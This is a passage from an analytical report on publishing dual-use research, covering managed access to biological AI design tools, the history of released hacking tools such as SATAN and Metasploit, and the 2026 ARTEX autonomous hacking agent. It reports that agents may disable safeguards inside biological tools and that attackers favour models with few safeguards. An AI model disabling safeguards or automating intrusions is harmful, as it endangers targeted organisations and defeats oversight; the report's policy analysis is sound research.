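The second case involved much more planning. In late 2023 a team led by Microsoft began a confidential study of how well DNA-synthesis companies could detect orders for dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the team's summary, open-source design programs could produce altered versions of such proteins that the companies' screening software didn't reliably catch.

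Wittmann and colleagues treated this like a zero-day vulnerability in software. They worked privately with the companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months, wrote patches for the screening programs, and waited until the patches were in wide use before publishing the study in *Science* in October 2025.

That left the question of what to do with the data and code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a consultation with government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint. As a compromise, the paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive materials.

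A researcher who wants access applies to IBBIS with their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the request is legitimate. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality before they receive anything.

The materials are tiered by hazard, with low-risk summaries at the bottom, sensitive technical data higher, and critical software pipelines at the top. The team therefore judged its pipeline more dangerous than most of its output. Screening companies can add a known sequence to their lists, but someone with the software could generate new sequences and try again after each patch to the screening.

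Under the scheme, IBBIS can declassify materials when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment intended to pay for the scheme permanently.

*Science* had to make an exception to its usual data-sharing practice when it endorsed tiered access as a way to handle an information hazard. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally done so. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* describes a check of 2,680 papers that *Science* published between 2021 and 2024. Every paper had a statement about access to its data, and 69% shared data online or in supplementary files.

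The advisers who dealt with the H5N1 papers in 2012 wanted a similar system, but no organisation existed to run it. IBBIS now runs one for a single study, though after sharing a file it relies on the user's honesty and the confidentiality agreement.

Few research groups could afford to copy the scheme. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a small, unnamed international organisation with very similar materials. It expected to spend staff time checking each applicant and to pay lawyers to draft agreements and look into export controls. Most university laboratories don't have a large company to pay for this.

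### Does it help to withhold the outputs?

In both cases, outsiders could get a similar generator, so withholding the outputs could protect people only if the outputs were hard to reproduce.

The test that scored the toxic molecules was a computer prediction based on public data, and a competent modeller could have rebuilt it. Someone who obtained the list would have had 40,000 guesses and all the chemistry still to do. The secrecy might have hindered a skilled chemist who couldn't program, but AI agents can now do much of the programming. Withholding the molecules was still sensible, because no drug developer needed them and the researchers could have shown them privately to officials who maintain lists of controlled chemicals.

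For the redesigned proteins, withholding the outputs protects more. The generators were open source, but the team could learn which designs escaped screening only by testing them against the programs that companies used. Four DNA-synthesis companies helped with this work. The records of what the programs caught and missed, a kind of run log, would save an attacker much of that testing. The patches make those records less useful, but only where companies have installed them and for designs that the patched programs catch.

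Keeping a finding secret matters most when the test that selected it is hard to repeat. If Urbina and colleagues had made their molecules and identified the few that were as poisonous as predicted, that short list would have deserved far stricter protection than the original 40,000 predictions. Kevin Esvelt made much the same argument about catalogues of animal viruses.

### Managed access to tools and data

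Developers can also restrict the part of the generator that is hardest to rebuild, usually the trained model or the laboratory data behind it, but few do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Many of these tools are harmless and need none, so the figure overstates the problem.

In a smaller study, RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced tools specifically for dangerous abilities. They rated 13 as a high concern and another 15 as needing a closer look (RAND, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*). According to the international report, eight of the 13 high-concern tools (61.5%) were fully open source. The field is also growing quickly, and Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*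 counts 1,196 models. Epoch AI publishes its database but shares the data on safeguards only on request (Epoch AI, *Biology AI Models Documentation*).

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats. They propose four levels of risk and distinguish between downloading a model and using it through an API, a connection to a copy that the developer hosts. The table lists their examples of each level.

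| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to another molecule | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Identified users who also have a reason to need it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
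| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and new laboratory data about their variants | Identified users with a specific project that requires it | Identified users who also have a reason to need it |

The checks become stricter with each level. An institutional email address may be enough for level 2. For level 3, the developer might hold a video call with the applicant or look at their publications. For level 4, the developer might ask for grant documents and contact one of the applicant's colleagues. Carter and Butchello borrowed these checks from DNA-synthesis companies, which already vet their customers.

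Access to a model can be less restricted through an API than by download, because the host keeps control of the model, while users who download it can remove its safeguards. The paper also distinguishes a model's code from its training data and weights. Code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. With the training data as well, anyone who can afford the computing power can build an equivalent model, and releasing the code with the weights provides the finished model.

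Some developers already limit access to their models, often for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein structure prediction model, through a hosted service, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. In early 2026 NTI said it would define the risk tiers more precisely and help build a platform to show how managed access could work.

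In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) also want developers to check their users, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. They argue that filtering a model's outputs can't work well in biology because no software can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. Checking users carefully avoids that problem, although it won't stop a legitimate scientist who means harm.

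Other researchers would start by restricting some of the data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, 0 to 4, for newly created data. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 4 covers data that links changes in potential pandemic viruses to greater spread, severity or ability to escape immunity. The researchers would lift the limits on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because fast sharing saves lives in an outbreak.

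For the most sensitive data, they recommend trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where scientists run their code on the data but can take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in Britain and the United States already use such systems for patient records. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would also have to stay there. The American engineering-biology consortium EBRC (2026) has also called on the federal government to build managed-access infrastructure for biological data.

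Some evidence suggests that controlling data would work. Two large biological models did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained one of the models further on the missing type of data and recovered part of the lost ability. This suggests that the data matters, but that a developer gains little by leaving out data anyone can download. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore concentrate on data not yet published. They acknowledge that their scheme would need revising if models could learn the dangerous properties from ordinary sequences alone.

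A more general threat to managed access is that AI agents may learn to rebuild restricted tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may be able to approximate such tools from published papers, documentation and open-source software. Agents might also restore abilities that developers had deliberately removed. The forum wants companies to test for this, and notes experimental evidence that agents may ignore or disable safeguards inside a biological tool. It therefore also recommends later checks, such as screening DNA orders. If agents do learn to rebuild these tools, restricting access to laboratory data will probably stay effective longer than restricting access to code, because agents can't run experiments without a laboratory.

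### Objections from open science and poorer institutions

Scientists who favour open release argue that it speeds up research and lets others find mistakes. Chan defended Biohub's decision by arguing that free tools help researchers everywhere work faster towards cures. Journals and funders often require openness, so a scientist who restricts a tool may have trouble publishing.

Carter and Butchello reply that most tools would carry few restrictions, and that a platform could give reviewers and other qualified scientists full access to the rest. Urbina's reviewers saw details that the public didn't, so restricted access can work for peer review. It works less well for finding errors later, because the people who find them are often users nobody would have thought to invite.

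Another objection is that the evidence of danger is too weak to justify controls. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were often speculative and concluded that the tools of the time posed no immediate risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of British AI policy, suggests that governments might do better to start with risk assessments and voluntary guidelines. Design tools have improved since, but it is still reasonable to ask for evidence about a particular tool before restricting it.

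Rules can also spread to data that don't need them. When NIH drafted a policy on controlled access to research data, FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, complained that the draft applied national-security standards to nearly everything, whatever the risk. That dispute was about privacy, but the same could happen with pathogen data. FABBS asked for tiers matched to the risk, as Bloomfield and colleagues also propose.

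Researchers outside rich institutions worry that they will struggle to prove they are legitimate. A new laboratory in a poor country may lack the familiar name, list of publications or large grant that an established university can easily offer as proof, even if the laboratory is closest to the next outbreak. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to review applications instead of leaving the decision to software.

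The authors mainly reply that open software isn't necessarily usable. Someone without powerful computers or programming skills can do little with a free download but could use a hosted tool. This is a strong argument for offering an API, but not for withholding the download. *HybridMolGen*'s developers acknowledge that their drug-design method could produce toxic compounds, yet promise to release both a hosted version and trained models that run on modest hardware. They say they will build in safety limits, but Carter and Butchello's warning about downloaded models applies to their models too.

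A hosted tool also gives its owner power over the people who use it. One interviewee pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests will make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. Others doubted that foreign researchers would trust a platform run by the US government.

CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, faces this problem with the AI system it is building for pandemic preparedness. It plans to set clear criteria in advance for every level of access. It discussed the system in March 2026 at a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa. Published criteria would make unfair refusals easier to challenge, if applicants could appeal to someone other than the tool's owner.

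## What followed the publication of Metasploit and other hacking tools?

Computer security has a longer history of open release than AI research. Since the 1990s, programmers have given away tools that look for weaknesses in other people's computers or break into them, and they have argued about every major release. The older tools couldn't do research on their own as an AI agent can, but their makers similarly had to choose whether to publish the tool, the flaws, or both.

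### SATAN, a scanner for known flaws

In April 1995 Dan Farmer, an American security specialist, and Wietse Venema, a programmer at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, released a free program called SATAN, short for Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. The user named a computer or a whole network and clicked a button. SATAN contacted each machine, identified the services it was running, and listed its apparent weaknesses, with a tutorial on how to repair each one.

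SATAN gave people a quick way to find flaws on new machines, but it did not exploit them. Every type of flaw it looked for was already public. Venema (1995) explained in *satan*, the release note he signed with Farmer, that intruders already had more aggressive tools. He and Farmer had such tools too, but chose not to release them.

They also gave defenders a head start. According to the plan quoted in *Summary*, a post to a mailing list for managers of Sun computers, selected experts would get the program on 24 February and some major sites would get it on 15 March, the day the documentation would become public. Everyone else would get the program on 5 April.

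Many people were still alarmed by the release of SATAN. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, quoted an industry newspaper that compared it to mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes. Dan Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over the release. In Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014), he recalls that a vice president and some lawyers told him he could stay if he gave SATAN only to the company's customers, helped turn it into a product, or did not release it. He refused and left.

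The more careful critics worried about how easy SATAN was to use. Brown noted that the flaws had been published before, but that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to look for them. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), or CERT/CC, examined a pre-release copy and concluded that an easy, widely available scanner would increase the threat to sites that had not fixed these flaws. It also expected people to modify SATAN to look for other weaknesses, and perhaps to add code for breaking in. Fisher (1995), in *A Look at SATAN*, pointed out that the design made it simple for users to add their own tests. Fisher worked for the US Energy Department's response team, which thought a system's safety would depend on who scanned it first. The team released a free program called Courtney that warned administrators when someone was scanning their systems.

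The wave of attacks feared after SATAN's release doesn't seem to have come. Within days, Christopher Klaus, who had written an earlier scanner, was joking on a mailing list that everyone had survived the hordes of hackers (Klaus (1995), in *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*). But nobody was in a good position to count the attacks. CERT/CC warned that many Unix services kept too few records to reveal a scan, so administrators might never have known that their networks had been scanned.

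The evidence about defenders is better. In late 1996, Farmer surveyed about 2,200 computers that hosted websites or other internet services, using simple tests that did not break into them. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer 1996, "Conclusions and Recommendations") reports that nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites, including those of banks and newspapers, had serious potential weaknesses.

| Group | Computers | Any serious potential weakness | Easy to break into |
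|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, credit unions, US federal sites, newspapers and sex sites | 1,734 | 65% | 31% |
| Randomly chosen computers | 469 | 33% | 17% |

Twenty months after SATAN's release, many organisations had not fixed flaws that anyone could find with a free program. The survey can't show whether SATAN had helped, because Farmer had no earlier figures for comparison. He also described the percentages as upper limits, since he never confirmed the weaknesses by exploiting them. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that defenders will fix flaws simply because they have a tool that finds them.

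Farmer published the totals without naming the vulnerable sites. He wondered in the report whether naming them would have been a better public service, since customers could then have complained or gone elsewhere. His caution was reasonable, because attackers could have used the list to find targets, but anyone with SATAN could have made a similar one.

Scanning later became a routine part of looking after a network. DShield's *More .wmf Woes*, a diary by volunteers who track internet attacks, describes SATAN, a network scanner, as having seemed unfair to defenders when it came out. When the diary was written about a decade later, its author thought no competent administrator would run a network without regular scans.

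### How Metasploit separates the tool from the flaws

Metasploit went further than SATAN because it could break into systems. H. D. Moore started it in 2003 while working as a penetration tester for a small security firm. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) explains that testers relied on a jumble of exploits from the internet, most of them badly documented and written for one set-up. To use one on a different system, a tester often had to take it apart first. Moore wanted a common design that would let people reuse the parts.

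Metasploit users plug separate pieces of code, called modules, into a general framework. An exploit module takes advantage of one specific flaw, as Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework* explains. A payload module does whatever the user wants done after the break-in, such as opening a command window on the other computer. The framework connects the two and handles the rest, so someone who discovers a new flaw needs to write only the part that concerns that flaw.

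Pairing exploits with payloads makes each new module more useful. Version 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads, or 513 possible pairs. By October 2006, Metasploit had 156 exploits and 76 payloads, or 11,856 pairs, based on the figures Moore gave Greenemeier (2006) in *Q&A*. Many of these pairs wouldn't work, because a payload has to suit the target's operating system. Still, users could combine a new exploit with a choice of payloads that its author didn't have to write.

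Metasploit's developers can decide separately about publishing the tool and the findings. In 2006 the project released the framework to everyone and let each exploit module's author choose when to publish the module. Moore said he usually waited for a patch but made exceptions when vendors were slow. Developers of an AI pipeline could likewise release the code and decide separately about each flaw it finds.

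The comparison has an important limit, because the Metasploit framework does little without its modules. It includes some tools for scanning and fuzzing, but a person usually has to discover a flaw and write the exploit before the framework can use it. Withholding a module therefore keeps that attack from Metasploit's users, but an AI pipeline may find the withheld flaw again by itself, as agents probably could with the common flaws in the Android study by Zhang and colleagues.

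An open framework also lets more people use a published finding. An exploit posted online in 2002 would have been useful mainly to people who could adapt it. After Metasploit, the same exploit could reach tens of thousands of people in a form they already knew how to run. A researcher deciding whether to publish a flaw therefore has to consider the tools that are already public.

### The argument over Metasploit

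Moore's main defence, as he told Lemos (2004) in *Security tool more harmful than helpful?*, was that many organisations didn't patch their systems until they saw a working attack. An administrator who could break into the company's own network could use the result to get money for repairs. Exploits also let people check that a patch had worked, and helped security vendors write rules for detecting attacks.

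Moore also saw exploits as a way to pressure vendors. He published a browser flaw every day in July 2006. Mozilla fixed problems quickly and tested more of its own code with tools that Moore's group had written. Opera fixed its flaws within weeks. Apple didn't reply, but later fixed one of its flaws. Moore said that Microsoft stopped sending him updates until someone posted a working exploit for one flaw, then told him the status of more than 90 others. This is only Moore's account, and he had reason to make his methods look effective. If it is accurate, Microsoft responded mainly to the exploit, while Mozilla also got lasting use from the tools.

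Critics thought Metasploit would mostly help people who couldn't otherwise attack anyone. Peter Lindstrom, an industry analyst, told Lemos it would interest about 10 serious researchers and 10,000 "kiddies". CRN's *Is The Metasploit Hacking Tool Too Good?*, from October 2006, compares Moore's work to that of an arms dealer because he made no attempt to control who used Metasploit. Moore estimated from the number of internet addresses that 90,000 people had downloaded the latest version that year, but nobody knew how many of them were criminals.

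Metasploit also became easier to use. Its developers had meant it for people who knew what they were doing, but about 90% of its users ran it on Windows, where it worked less well than on Unix. "We're starting to give in," Moore told Greenemeier when asked why the project was adding a graphical interface. The interface helped beginners, who couldn't manage without it, more than it helped skilled attackers.

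Moore and some others replied that attackers would get exploits anyway. Companies such as Core Security and Immunity already sold similar tools, and Stephen Northcutt of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Lemos that attackers were writing exploits by hand. These are good answers to a claim that Metasploit created a new kind of attack, but they don't address Lindstrom's point about how many people would be able to carry out the attacks. A free download reaches a different group from a tool sold for thousands of dollars by a company that knows its customers.

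Jeremiah Grossman, the founder of WhiteHat Security, wrote in Dark Reading that a new technique is most profitable when only a few skilled attackers know it. Once someone writes a simple tool, many more people join in, total losses rise, and the first attackers make less money. The losses then push defenders to fix the problem. On this account, a public tool can increase harm in the short term and reduce it later, so whether it seems good on balance depends partly on when someone measures the harm.

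As a modest safeguard, Metasploit's developers put recognisable patterns into the software so that security products could detect attacks made with it. But in 2006 they were preparing a feature that disguised browser attacks, and Moore had written an exploit that 26 virus scanners missed, for a patched flaw in Internet Explorer. The criticism continued after the security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009. TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, written around the tool's tenth year, reports complaints that Metasploit published exploits too fast, such as one for a Java flaw that had no patch.

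Moore also had a stake in this. He told Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019) that in the early days people often didn't think Metasploit was safe or even legal to use, and that the project benefited somewhat from the controversy. Metasploit's success probably did more to settle the professional argument than any evidence about attacks. Penetration testers adopted it, employers paid for it, and it became a standard part of the job.

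### Charlie Miller keeps the flaws and explains the method

SATAN and Metasploit mostly dealt with flaws that someone had already found. A fuzzer can find new ones, using crashes as its scoring test, so it is closer to an AI research pipeline.

In March 2010 the security researcher Charlie Miller gave a talk about fuzzing at CanSecWest, a conference in Vancouver. His fuzzer was deliberately crude. WeLiveSecurity's *Run It's the Fuzz* (2010) describes a short script that repeatedly made one tiny random change to a PDF or PowerPoint file, opened the file in a program and checked for a crash. Miller tried it on Apple's Preview, Adobe Reader, Microsoft PowerPoint and OpenOffice, then worked out which crashes an attacker could exploit.

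Miller found about 20 serious flaws. WeLiveSecurity reports that all 20 were in Preview, with another three or four in each of the other programs, while other reports count 20 across all the products. *Pwn2Own winner tells Apple, Microsoft to find their own bugs* (Keizer, 2010) quotes Miller as saying he was surprised and disappointed that such simple work had found anything.

Miller then refused to give the flaws to the vendors. "What I can do is tell them how to find these bugs," he said, according to ITBusiness.ca. If he handed over the list, Apple and the others would fix 20 flaws and carry on as before. If they had to repeat his search, they might start fuzzing their own products properly and find many more. He also planned to present statistics, such as how many crashes the fuzzer produced and how many were distinct (iTnews' *20 zero-day flaws in Apple's OS X to be revealed at conference*).

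This is an early case of publishing the method and withholding the findings. Unlike Zhang's group in 2026, Miller withheld the flaws from the vendors, the only people who could fix them. Users of the software stayed exposed until the vendors found the flaws themselves, and some vendors might never have looked.

Miller's secrecy about the flaws also gave little protection against attackers. By his own account the work was trivial, so anyone who listened to the talk could have rebuilt the fuzzer in an afternoon and probably found some of the same flaws, although working out which crashes were exploitable was harder. Withholding the flaws made sense only as a way to change how large companies tested their software, and for that purpose he could have reported the 20 flaws and given the same talk. Reporting them would have spared the vendors the embarrassment of having to search, but perhaps he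 thought that embarrassment would make them change.

Defenders took up fuzzing on a large scale. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs fuzzers continuously on open-source programs and reports flaws privately to their maintainers. The fuzzers are public, so attackers can use them too, but defenders can run them for months on many computers before each release. By the time an attacker tries the same search, defenders have often fixed the easiest flaws. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for publishing a pipeline and disclosing its findings carefully.

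Defensive fuzzing depends on somebody paying for the computers and somebody else fixing the flaws, which is hard for small projects such as cURL. A fuzzer also finds crashes but doesn't write exploits. In 2010, and for years afterwards, turning a crash into an exploit took a person with rare skills, which gave defenders some time even when attackers found the same flaw.

### The quarrel over free attack tools

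By 2019 the argument had moved from single exploits to many kinds of free tools, including programs that steal passwords or control a computer after a break-in. Andrew Thompson, who worked on tracking attackers at the security company Mandiant, argued that testers needed such tools but that this didn't justify giving them to everyone on the internet. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) replied that he offered few real solutions and was repeating old disputes about encryption and the disclosure of flaws.

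Thompson's side had a good point about cost. In *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, scriptjunkie (2019) lists arguments for and against, including that public tools give attackers free, disposable capabilities that are hard to trace to them. A government or gang that writes its own tool has to pay programmers, and loses that investment when somebody discovers the tool. Investigators can also recognise a private tool the next time they see it, but they learn little about an intruder's identity from a free program that thousands of testers also use.

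Supporters of publication usually answered that attackers would otherwise write their own tools. One reply, in Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, is that they often do, and that defenders then face a tool nobody has studied. Both claims can be true, since a well-funded group can write a new tool but needs time to do it. The main disagreement is over whether taking up attackers' time matters more than what defenders learn from a public tool. scriptjunkie adds that free tools let people without money or connections learn the trade, a benefit that is harder to compare with the others.

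As scriptjunkie also noted, most people who release attack tools already think it is right to do so, so mainly those who were already cautious would have obeyed a voluntary rule. Laws have focused on the maker's purpose. *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering* explains that the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to ban making or distributing programs designed primarily for committing certain crimes. Germany and Britain passed such laws, but the paper reports no known prosecution of a security researcher. It is hard to show that a tool testers use was designed mainly for crime.

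Selling a tool only to approved buyers has worked imperfectly. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, mention that the makers of commercial programs such as Cobalt Strike, which testers use to control computers they have broken into, often check their customers' backgrounds. But Patrick Fussell, who leads a team of testers at IBM, writes that cracked copies and imitations have always followed the genuine tools (IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*). A criminal who fails the check can also use free tools with similar functions.

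During this period, Endgame, a security firm that later joined Elastic, released something quite close to an AI research pipeline. The system learned by trial and error how to alter malicious programs so that an AI virus detector would miss them. Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, written just after OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, gives three reasons for releasing it. The system attacked a detector that resembled commercial products without copying any of them, criminals had easier ways to avoid detection, and Endgame published the best defence it knew at the same time.

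Its researchers also said that anyone planning a release should discuss it with people who had no stake in its publication. Even after such a discussion, the same training method could work against a real product. The company's second reason would also weaken if defenders closed off the easier ways to avoid detection.

### Do published exploits cause attacks?

Attackers use published tools. Fussell says that Mimikatz, a program for stealing Windows passwords, became a regular part of government-backed break-ins almost as soon as it came out, and that criminals have used common testing tools in ransomware attacks. This shows that the tools are convenient, but not how many of the attacks would have failed or never started without them.

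Evidence about timing has a similar problem. In 2004 Lemos quoted a report by the research firm Forrester, which found that attacks "explode" after hackers write scripts that make them easy. The pattern is plausible, but attackers and exploit writers both prefer flaws in popular software, so exploits and attacks will tend to appear together even if neither causes the other.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, 100 of them in widely used software and 900 in obscure software. Attackers ignore Metasploit and exploit half of the first group and 2% of the second. Metasploit's contributors write modules for 60 flaws in the first group and 100 in the second.

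| Flaws | Number | Attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular software, with a module | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Popular software, no module | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Obscure software, with a module | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Obscure software, no module | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| All flaws with a module | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| All flaws without a module | 840 | 36 | 4% |

The modules have no effect in this example, even though the last two rows show that flaws with a module were nearly five times as likely to be attacked. Comparing popular flaws only with other popular flaws removes the error here, but real flaws also differ in how easy they are to exploit and how much an attacker gains, which are harder to measure.

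Tracking attacks on a single flaw over time helps somewhat. If attacks jump on the day someone publishes an exploit, the software's popularity can't fully explain the jump, because the software was just as popular the day before. But the same news may have prompted one person to write the exploit and others to start attacking. A stronger test would use publication delays unrelated to the flaw, such as a module released a week late because its author was on holiday.

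Counting recorded attacks can also make publication look more harmful than it is. Publishing an exploit helps defenders write detection rules, so recorded attacks may rise because defenders have started to recognise them, while undetected attacks from before publication may never appear in the figures. Metasploit's built-in patterns could help researchers separate attacks made with the tool from others, at least when the attacker hasn't changed those patterns.

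### React2Shell

A flaw announced in December 2025 shows how difficult it is to tell these effects apart. React, developed at Meta, is a widely used set of building blocks for websites. The researcher Lachlan Davidson found that a part of React that runs on servers could let a stranger take control of the server without logging in. He reported this privately on 29 November, and the React team released a patch and announced the flaw on 3 December. The flaw, which people called React2Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10.

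Decipher's *Broad Exploit Activity Targets React2Shell Flaw* (2025) reports that researchers began seeing attempts to exploit the flaw immediately after it was announced, from both ordinary criminals and more deliberate groups. Several supposed exploits were circulating publicly, but some didn't work.

In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Rapid7 (2025) reported that by 4:30 p.m. US Eastern time on 4 December it had confirmed that another researcher's working exploit was public. Davidson published his own the next day, and a Metasploit module was also available. That morning CISA added React2Shell to its list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. By 8 December the security company VulnCheck had counted nearly 100 working public exploits, many adapted from earlier ones, and was seeing hundreds of attempts on its decoy systems (Black (2025), in *Reacting to Shells*).

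Douglas McKee, a director at Rapid7, later wrote that attackers had used a public exploit against more than 50 organisations within hours (SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*). That may well be right, but the first attempts came before Rapid7 had confirmed a working public exploit, which suggests that public code wasn't the only cause. Some of those attackers may have been running broken public exploits, and others may have studied the patch, which reveals the old version's flaw to anyone who can read the code.

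Public exploits probably mattered more in the following days. The security company Sophos expected them to lead to wider, more opportunistic attacks (*React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution*), and the growing number of attempts is consistent with that. But the hundredth exploit can't have added much to the first few. Skilled attackers didn't need the Metasploit module by the time it appeared, although it may have helped attackers who could use little besides Metasploit.

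Davidson followed the usual rules of coordinated disclosure, and the React team produced a patch in four days. The weak point was installation, which thousands of organisations had to do themselves. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, tries to allow for this by generally waiting 30 days after a patch before publishing the details. The same wait would have made little difference in Davidson's case, because another researcher's exploit was public within about a day. Such a delay works only when the flaw is hard to work out from the patch, or when everyone who could work it out agrees to wait.

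### Publishing exploits when AI can write them

McKee uses React2Shell to argue for publishing exploits. He accepts that unskilled attackers will run public code, but says that capable groups write their own anyway, so secrecy leaves only the defenders ignorant. He thinks AI helps both sides. A security company can give a public exploit to a model and get detection rules almost immediately. Rapid7 owns Metasploit and sells security products, so McKee is hardly neutral, but he also calls for more discipline about when and how people publish.

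His argument holds better for some defenders than others. Detection rules help a company with a security team or a good supplier, but not a small business whose website a contractor built three years ago. A public exploit makes that business an easier target. In a case like React2Shell, the benefit goes mostly to well-prepared organisations, which were also the most likely to have installed the patch.

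Fussell expects AI to have the opposite effect on publication. Six years ago, he writes, a less experienced attacker who read about a new technique still had to set up a laboratory, make mistakes and learn how to use it, which gave defenders time. Models now learn from published research and help people with little experience use it. He thinks the best new work will move into private groups, where members can share it without it ending up in a model's training data. Newcomers would lose some of the openness that helped his generation learn, and security teams would lose some of the public research they depend on.

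A third possibility is that single exploits become less important. If an agent can produce a working exploit from a patch in an hour, a public exploit saves an attacker about an hour, and saves the same for a defender who wants to test a repair. Withholding it would protect almost nobody. Security would then depend on who has the agent, how good the model is, and how quickly people install patches. React2Shell was already close to this, since skilled people produced a working exploit from the patch in about a day.

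In 2025 Happe and Cito still thought the older rules could cover AI agents. They examined 15 experimental hacking agents, some of them their own, and found that the makers of 10 had released the code. They recommended that researchers disclose individual flaws to vendors but treat scaffolds and prompts like ordinary testing tools, which the security industry commonly gives away. They compared them most closely to programs like sqlmap, which carries out one type of attack on any website and doesn't contain a secret flaw in a particular product. They wanted other safeguards for the extra risk from autonomy, such as having a person approve dangerous actions.

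The comparison is fair for each of an agent's abilities taken separately. Defenders adapted to scanners, fuzzers and Metasploit, and came to depend on some of them. But a skilled person had to connect the steps by recognising which crash mattered, writing the exploit and choosing the target. An agent that does all of this removes the delays that made the older tools tolerable. In a 2026 paper with Sandra Wachter, Happe and Cito no longer treated agents like ordinary testing tools.

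## What happened when autonomous attack frameworks were released?

In July 2026 a developer known as Autumn-27 published a free hacking agent called ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 8 October the developer took it down because criminals and government-backed groups were using it. Other people already had the code, and by late November several times as many copies were running as when it was removed.

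ARTEX is a scaffold that runs on a language model the user supplies. The user names a target and states a goal in plain language, and a team of agents divides the work of studying the target, breaking in and taking data. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Claude and GPT among the models ARTEX can use, but says attackers mostly choose Chinese models. The small DeepSeek models are the most popular because they are cheap, are capable enough and have few safeguards.

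### From release to the December warnings

Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August, while the FBI dates it to July. The FBI also says the project gathered between 1,500 and 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, within ten weeks. Ten weeks before the removal was 30 July, so a release in late July fits best.

Misuse began within weeks of release. The FBI says malicious use had begun by August, with targets including banks, hospitals, government bodies and chipmakers. In South Korea, thieves used ARTEX against financial companies and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

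On 8 October, Autumn-27 posted a statement denying any connection with the attacks and calling malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" (quoted in Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). The developer had meant ARTEX for testers with permission and an agreed scope, and now planned to make it closed source and stop updating it. An English translation of the Chinese original appeared on GitHub the same day.

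Later in October, security companies began to describe larger campaigns. Microsoft reported on the 21st that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX to attack ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud accounts belonging to other organisations, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The FBI went further, writing in its alert that the attack "enabled access" to that many accounts. Microsoft's narrower description is safer to use, because Microsoft investigated the attack and attempted sign-ins can fail. In several cases, the group gained powerful access inside an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it.

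CrowdStrike, another security company, found a second Chinese group using ARTEX against more than 200 organisations over 11 days. The attackers planted malware at nine of them. Targeting so many organisations at once would ordinarily take a large team.

The official warnings followed over the next few weeks. The FBI issued its alert on 13 November. On 30 November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) named ARTEX and four similar programs and said the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. CISA emailed the alert to subscribers on 1 December, so some reports give that date.

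CISA did not say how many incidents occurred or how many were successful break-ins. A spokesperson also declined to say how many federal agencies had been breached, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts. According to Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, these alerts concerned familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

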